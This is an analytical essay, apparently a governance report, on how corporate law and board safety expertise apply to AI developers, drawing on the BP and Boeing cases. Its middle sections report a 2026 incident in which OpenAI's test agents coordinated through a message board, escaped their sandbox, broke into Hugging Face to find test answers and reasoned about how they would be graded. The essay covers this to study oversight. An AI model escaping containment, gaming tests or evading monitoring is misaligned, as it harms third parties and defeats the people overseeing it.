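The 2026 Boeing ruling also makes it harder to sue AI company directors over the speed of development. The shareholders claimed that Boeing's directors had put profit before compliance by keeping production targets that the factories could not meet safely and lawfully. Debevoise reports that the claim failed because the shareholders had not alleged that the targets themselves broke the law, and because the directors' knowledge of general safety risks was not enough to show bad faith. An AI company's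 directors could defend an aggressive release schedule on the same grounds.

*The Ungovernable Machine* advises a company's chief lawyer to present the control of self-improving AI to the board as a matter of legal compliance and safety, not as a business risk. This would help the directors take it seriously, but it would also make them easier to sue if they did nothing. A lawyer mainly trying to protect the directors might prefer to call it a business risk. The label can't create a legal duty, so the argument depends heavily on what legislators have required.

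### What the new laws add

Several recent laws give AI developers duties that a board could fail to monitor:

| Law | What it requires of the largest developers |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents and summaries of risk assessments |
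| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo annual audits from 2028 |

These laws resolve much of the objection. A board that never asked whether the company was following its published framework would be neglecting legal compliance, whereas it was not clear that SolarWinds' directors had done so. California's SB 53 also covers loss of control directly. According to *The Ungovernable Machine*, a critical safety incident under the law can include a model deceiving its developers to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

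SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Boeing had no such channel before the 737 MAX crashes. If an AI company's board received such a report and did nothing, its directors could not claim that they were never warned.

But under SB 53 the company largely decides what its framework contains. If the framework is weak, directors could check carefully that managers were following it, and shareholders would have little ground for a suit based on the statute. The EU's rules go further because they require developers to reduce systemic risks, not just describe how they would. They also carry fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, while a violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million. Shareholders suing on a company's behalf have to show what the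 company lost, and $1 million is very little to a developer of this size.

The legal breach must also be closely connected to the harm. Suppose directors know their company has filed an incident report late, and six months later somebody uses its model to attack a power grid. We can infer almost nothing from the late report about whether the board could have prevented the attack. The shareholders would have a much stronger case if the directors had known that managers were skipping the tests promised in the framework, and those tests would have revealed the model's ability to attack power grids.

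The EU AI Act places its duties and fines for general-purpose models on the companies that provide them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* overstates the law when it claims that the Act makes directors personally liable if their oversight is lacking. A director's personal liability would have to come from company law, which for Anthropic and OpenAI means Delaware's test of bad faith.

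### Getting the company's records

In March 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to the kind of internal records that the first Boeing suit relied on. *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025), a magistrate's report in the Court of Chancery, describes the changes as the most sweeping in at least a generation.

A shareholder with a proper purpose can still obtain nine defined categories of records, including the minutes of board and committee meetings. If the company kept no minutes, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent", but only as far as necessary. For most other records, such as emails between directors, the shareholder must now show a "compelling need" and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the particular records are necessary and essential. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*,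 shareholders previously had to show only that this was more likely than not, and the new law partly codifies what most judges were already doing.

Under the new rules, the claim that Boeing's board had no system for overseeing safety would probably have survived, because the shareholders could still have got the committee charters and minutes. The claim about the months between the crashes would have been harder to plead, because it drew on Muilenburg's messages to the directors and the talking points for their November call. Shareholders suing an AI company's board would face the same difficulty if the important warnings came by email or text message.

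The new law could also exclude some safety briefings. One of its categories covers materials that directors received in connection with action taken by the board. A company could argue that a safety briefing falls outside this category if the board made no decision afterwards, even though oversight suits are often about boards that did nothing.

If a company has handed over only formal records, judges will also have less reason to assume, as Zurn did in 2021, that missing records don't exist. Minutes will therefore matter more to both sides. Debevoise thinks Boeing's later board benefited because its records showed the risk, who was responsible for each problem, and what they were doing about it.

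Courts have so far said little about the new tests. In *Moran*, the shareholder won nearly everything he asked for, but the company had failed to defend itself, so the result is a poor guide to a contested case. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 the court upheld two other sections of the 2025 act. The challengers had not attacked the section on records, so the court left it in force without ruling on it.

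A month later the same court held, by three votes to two, that in exceptional circumstances a judge may consider evidence that emerged after the shareholder demanded the records, according to Rosenello and Brown. If a model caused a serious incident while a company was still resisting a demand, the shareholder might be able to use the incident as evidence. However, it is unclear whether the court was applying the 2025 version of the law.

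### No test case yet

By mid-November 2026, no shareholder appeared to have publicly sued the board of an AI developer for failing to oversee catastrophic risk. This is only weak evidence that nobody is preparing to sue, because shareholders usually demand records privately, and the public may hear of a demand only if the company refuses and the dispute goes to court.

Shareholders have sued over other risks from AI. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reports a derivative suit alleging that Alphabet's directors ignored warnings that the company was unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints. *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* (Konnath, 2026) describes a similar suit against Apple's directors and executives. Copyright is an easier subject for such a claim because shareholders can point to a law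 the company allegedly broke and to lawsuits that have cost it money. Both suits are in federal court in California and so far contain only allegations.

The suits about catastrophic risk have come from plaintiffs other than shareholders. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida has also asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. These plaintiffs don't have to prove that any director acted in bad faith. But if one of them won, a shareholder could cite the court's finding that the company had broken the law, and what that had cost.

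## What the cases imply for safety expertise on AI company boards

Delaware law requires little of an AI company's directors. The BP and Boeing cases are a better guide to what a good board would do, although the three bodies that judged those boards would each look for something different at an AI developer.

The CSB asked BP to appoint a director who understood refineries and major accidents. At an AI company, the equivalent is someone who knows how AI systems fail dangerously. She would know how a model can learn to cheat at its tasks, behave well only when it recognises a test, or get out of the computer environment meant to contain it, and how a criminal could use it to attack a power grid or make a weapon. The refinery expert the CSB wanted might not have understood BP's deepwater wells. Similarly, hardly anyone knows all of these AI risks well, so an AI company probably needs two or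 three such directors.

The Delaware court looked for a committee, a schedule and a reporting channel. A company can quickly set up all three on paper, so their existence alone is weak evidence of good oversight. The Baker Panel cared more about whether BP's directors made sure that the safeguards worked. To follow its advice, an AI company's directors would ask for evidence about each important safeguard, including some from people who don't report to the managers in charge.

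OpenAI is the best case for testing these ideas. It already had an independent safety committee with an expert chair when its AI agents (models that can take actions such as running code) broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). At first it only made recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it would have to examine. In August OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter to the board (OpenAI, 2024). He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works mostly on AI safety, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and making models harder to fool. A month later, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body with Kolter as its chair (OpenAI, *An update on our safety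 & security practices*, 2024).

The Decoder lists the other members at that time as Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Nakasone had led the National Security Agency, so the committee had a member who knew about cyberattacks as well as one who knew about AI.

BP had nobody comparable to Kolter on its board before Texas City. Even so, he might have met only part of the CSB's standard, which included operating experience, because OpenAI introduced him as a professor and researcher. Someone who has studied how models fail may not know how testing at a large developer goes wrong when staff are busy.

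The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which formally controls the business. In 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it would put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. Under the agreement with California, Kolter does not sit on the board of the business but may attend all its meetings and see the information it gets about AI safety, as Fortune (2025) reported.

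This gives the committee far more power than BP's independent monitor, who could only advise. But a veto over releases is of little use against a model the company never plans to release, and a model of that kind did most of the damage in July 2026. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have asked about unreleased ones.

### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

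ExploitGym tests whether an AI model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated computers with no direct internet access, and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and eventually used it to get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

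The following dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop |
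| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control, and closed the routes they knew of |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet, a day after OpenAI had restarted the tests | No sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's security staff, who then found the link to Hugging Face |

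OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for its response in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The admission makes the account more believable because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing it.

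#### What the directors heard

On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls (OpenAI, 2026). The committee therefore knew about the attack no later than a day after OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. Boeing's directors were much slower, holding their first call 25 days after the Lion Air crash.

The warnings before the attack matter more, but there is little public information about what the board knew of them. OpenAI has not said when it first told any director about the agents' message board, the 27 June decision to let the run continue, or the break-in in early July. If its own incident leaders did not know about the message board, the directors probably didn't either, but that is an inference. It is also unknown whether anyone consulted the committee before the tests restarted on 7 July,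 what its members asked afterwards, or whether they were involved in the pause in training that followed. OpenAI's August post explains the pause without mentioning the committee, and Сизов reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

Outside investigators have not filled this gap. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour by AI models, to examine the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together. The late-May sighting, the alert of 27 June and the outage all fall outside that week, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how the company handled them. A committee that wanted to know why nobody stopped the run in June would need an outside investigation that covered events from May onward. The committee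 may have arranged one privately.

On this evidence, a lack of information explains the directors' part in the failure better than a lack of expertise does. The chair knew the subject, but news of the problems seems to have stopped several levels below him, as it did at BP. Without the committee's minutes, it is impossible to judge whether its members also made too little effort.

Expertise could still have made a difference below board level. The on-call staff saw network probing, a familiar security problem, and did not stop the run. An alignment specialist who learned that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages and using the server to get into other systems would probably have been much more alarmed. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its old categories of safety and security incidents. The Baker Panel had a similar concern when it asked for process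 safety knowledge among BP's managers and workers.

#### A question for the committee

OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's most important training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI believes the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat too optimistic, because the company improved the software after studying the attack.

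In the spring of 2026, any OpenAI director could have asked which of the company's most capable models were running without this monitoring. The answer would have been alarming, because OpenAI was deliberately testing its models' ability to break into computers with some safeguards off, and nobody was reading the models' reasoning during the tests. Asking BP whether its new safety rules applied to the rigs it hired would have exposed a similar gap.

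### An AI version of the injury rate

BP's leaders were reassured by an injury rate that was a poor measure of the risk of explosions. The nearest equivalent for an AI company may be the rate at which its public product misbehaves. This analogy is an inference from BP's case that neither OpenAI nor BP's investigators have drawn.

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's record is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave in an internal test without those protections.

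Suppose that a company measures dangerous actions per 100,000 runs in two successive years. The figures below are invented:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the product's safeguards | 100 | 400 |
| Reduction from the safeguards | 20-fold | 100-fold |
| Public product | 5 | 4 |

The public product has improved by 20 per cent while the underlying model has become four times as dangerous. Directors who see only the last row will think safety has improved. But the first row shows the risk if the company runs the second model without the safeguards in an internal test, or if someone steals it.

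The public product's record is better evidence than BP's injury rate was. Falls and explosions have largely separate causes, whereas the public product and the internal test can use the same model, so training that makes the model behave better should improve the results of both. But a director can't tell from the product's record alone whether the model has improved or only the protections around it, so the director also needs the internal test result.

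Safety test scores can also rise without any gain in safety, because a model that can infer what its examiners are looking for might behave well in the test and differently elsewhere. OpenAI found agents in the July tests reasoning about how the test would be marked.

Leading indicators are possible in AI too. Before the attack, a committee could have asked for figures such as these:

| Figure | What it would have shown |
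|---|---|
| Share of tests with monitoring of the models' reasoning | None for the ExploitGym runs involved |
| Test tasks that no model had ever solved | 198 of 898 |
| Cases of agents reaching the internet against the rules | At least one known to staff by late May |
| Serious alerts after which a run continued | At least one, on 27 June |

The second figure matters because 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the attack were among those 198. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they kept looking for other ways to do it. A director without training in AI would probably not have seen unsolved test questions as a hazard, but a specialist might have.

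OpenAI also discovered only afterwards that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, even though the company already had the data. BP, by contrast, knew that leaks at Texas City were rising.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

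1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

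The board clause, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, calls for "an independent committee of the board of directors" but does not require its members to know anything about AI. It also sets no meeting schedule, so a committee with no knowledge of AI could satisfy it by meeting once a year.

Boeing's settlement was stricter on both points. It required at least three directors with a relevant background, and the safety chief had to report to the full board at least twice a year. A court had also approved the settlement, while nobody can enforce the Accord. But Boeing's directors were to get their reports from company employees. The Accord adds outside auditors who report to the directors, much like the independent monitor the Baker Panel wanted for BP. In effect, the signatories accepted the kind of checking the Baker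 Panel recommended and the kind of committee the Delaware court looked for, but not the expert director the CSB asked for.

The outside auditor may matter most. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can choose a friendly auditor and give it a narrow task, at least until the signatories agree on the common standards they have promised to develop. A board committee that includes an expert would be better able to notice when the task is too narrow.

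The Accord would have changed little at OpenAI before July, because the company already had the committee. An outside auditor might have found that nobody was monitoring the ExploitGym tests, but only if the audit covered internal tests of models that OpenAI did not plan to release. The Accord calls for monitoring during "training and deployment", and a company could argue that such a test is neither, although the promise to stop models from hacking is not limited to those stages.

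### Where AI differs from refineries and aircraft

AI safety has no body of settled knowledge comparable to the textbooks, codes and long accident history that process safety had by 2005. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, thinks AI could fully automate AI research within several months or only after several years, and the timing affects how urgently a board should act. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) also warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", which other experts doubt. Because experts disagree on such questions, a company that appoints only one may be choosing a side.

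But much of what went wrong at OpenAI could have been prevented with established knowledge of computer security and incident response. Many agents shared the same login for the package server, staff who saw agents break the rules did not get the news to the right people, and a test continued after a serious alert. Similarly, an expert would have been useful to BP even before refineries had agreed on indicators of process safety. Where the science is unsettled, an expert can stop managers from presenting a good test result as proof that a model is safe. Two experts who disagree would be more likely to stop them.

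#### Ties to the developers

Most people who know how the largest AI models fail have worked for the companies that build them. Christiano, for example, helped develop a central method of training models at OpenAI, left in 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The BP case gives reason to worry about these ties, because outside engineers found hazards that BP's safety auditors had missed.

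A former employee can still be critical of the company. When Christiano joined the board, he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A company can also choose one director with inside knowledge of its technology and another from nuclear power, aviation or computer security, as BP did when it chose the members of the Baker Panel. It can require both to give up any financial interest in AI developers beyond their fees. Outsiders cannot tell how hard either director pushes in private, and Christiano himself asks people to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

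#### Models that change between meetings

An AI developer may train a new model between one board meeting and the next, while a refinery tower changes little in that time. Wolfe-Pereira, quoted in Governance Intelligence, blames the attack on governance that relies on "documentation, static settings and occasional reviews".

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that a safety committee meets every 90 days and that the meeting dates have nothing to do with events. About 46 days passed between the late-May sighting and the first break-in at Hugging Face, and four days between the restart of the tests and that break-in. The chances of a scheduled meeting in each period are:

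- From the late-May sighting to the break-in: 46/90 ≈ 51 per cent
- From the restart of the tests to the break-in: 4/90 ≈ 4 per cent

If someone had reported the first warning, the committee would have had an even chance of hearing about it in time through its ordinary meetings. It would have had almost no chance of stopping the restart, and meeting every month would have raised that chance only to about 13 per cent.

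Directors can deal with this by approving rules in advance. Since the attack, OpenAI has expected staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A board could require management to have such a rule and to tell the committee's chair within a day whenever someone uses or overrides it. Kolter would then have heard about the decision of 27 June two weeks before the break-in. He would still have depended on somebody recognising the alert as severe, so the night shift's knowledge matters as much as the board's.

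#### Founders who control the board

Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who opposes him. A safety expert on such a board can ask good questions but can't make the founder act on the answers. At Boeing and BP, no single person controlled the company, and the board could dismiss the chief executive.

Safety expertise on the board does not fix this. OpenAI's arrangement helps somewhat, because the safety committee sits in the nonprofit and the company has made written promises to two attorneys general. At other companies, an expert director's main power is to resign and explain why, which would embarrass a company that was selling shares or seeking government contracts. Resigning is a crude form of pressure, and she can use it only once. A founder-controlled company needs a regulator, or outside evaluators with the right to publish their findings,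 more than it needs another director.

### Who else should report to the directors

Several proposals would give directors information from someone other than the chief executive. An internal audit team, for example, checks other employees' work and reports to the board, so managers don't judge their own work. The Accord's second layer could become such a team if the company keeps it separate from the engineers who run the controls.

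Companies disagree about where such specialists should work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI moved its specialists in biological and cyber risks into the teams that build its systems. One argument for this is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, while specialists who work beside the engineers can influence the design. BP made a similar choice when it disbanded Amoco's central process safety group. BP's example is a reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out the change, because a company can put most of its specialists with the engineers and still keep a small separate team that reports to the directors.

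#### Outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside researchers work inside their companies. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems, though not to the designs of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented them as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord.

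Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

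thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. METR has already said that OpenAI redacted some of what it could share from an earlier pilot. OpenAI does have a legitimate reason to keep its designs from competitors. But that is a reason to redact what the public sees, not what the safety committee sees, since directors have a duty to keep the company's secrets. The committee could insist on receiving every report in full and on meeting the evaluators without managers in the room. An expert director would be especially useful at such a meeting, because she could tell whether a missing piece of evidence matters.

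#### Employees

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. They dispute its account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, they write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They ask for clear rules on working with outside experts and argue that safety staff "see risks before anyone else".

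The three are not neutral, and outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence behind the dismissals. But even if the dismissals were justified, the committee has reason to find out whether people are afraid. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At Boeing, some employees still feared retaliation even though an ombudsperson had access to the directors. The committee could survey the safety staff anonymously, as the Baker Panel surveyed BP's workers, and have an outside firm report the results to it directly.

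#### Voluntary boards or enforceable rules

Some critics think this leaves too much to the companies. Branch (2026) argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that voluntary risk management can't control a technology that could harm people far outside the company, and he wants Congress to set legally enforceable standards. The attack supports part of his case, because OpenAI chose which safeguards to turn off and Hugging Face suffered the consequences without having a say.

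Enforceable rules do not remove the need for expert directors, however. BP and Boeing both had safety regulators, and the disasters still happened. Regulators look at a company from outside, usually some time after the event, while directors can demand an answer the same day. If Congress made the Accord law, which its text suggests might eventually make sense, it would also have to decide whether to require that someone on the committee understand how these systems fail, a requirement the signatories left out.
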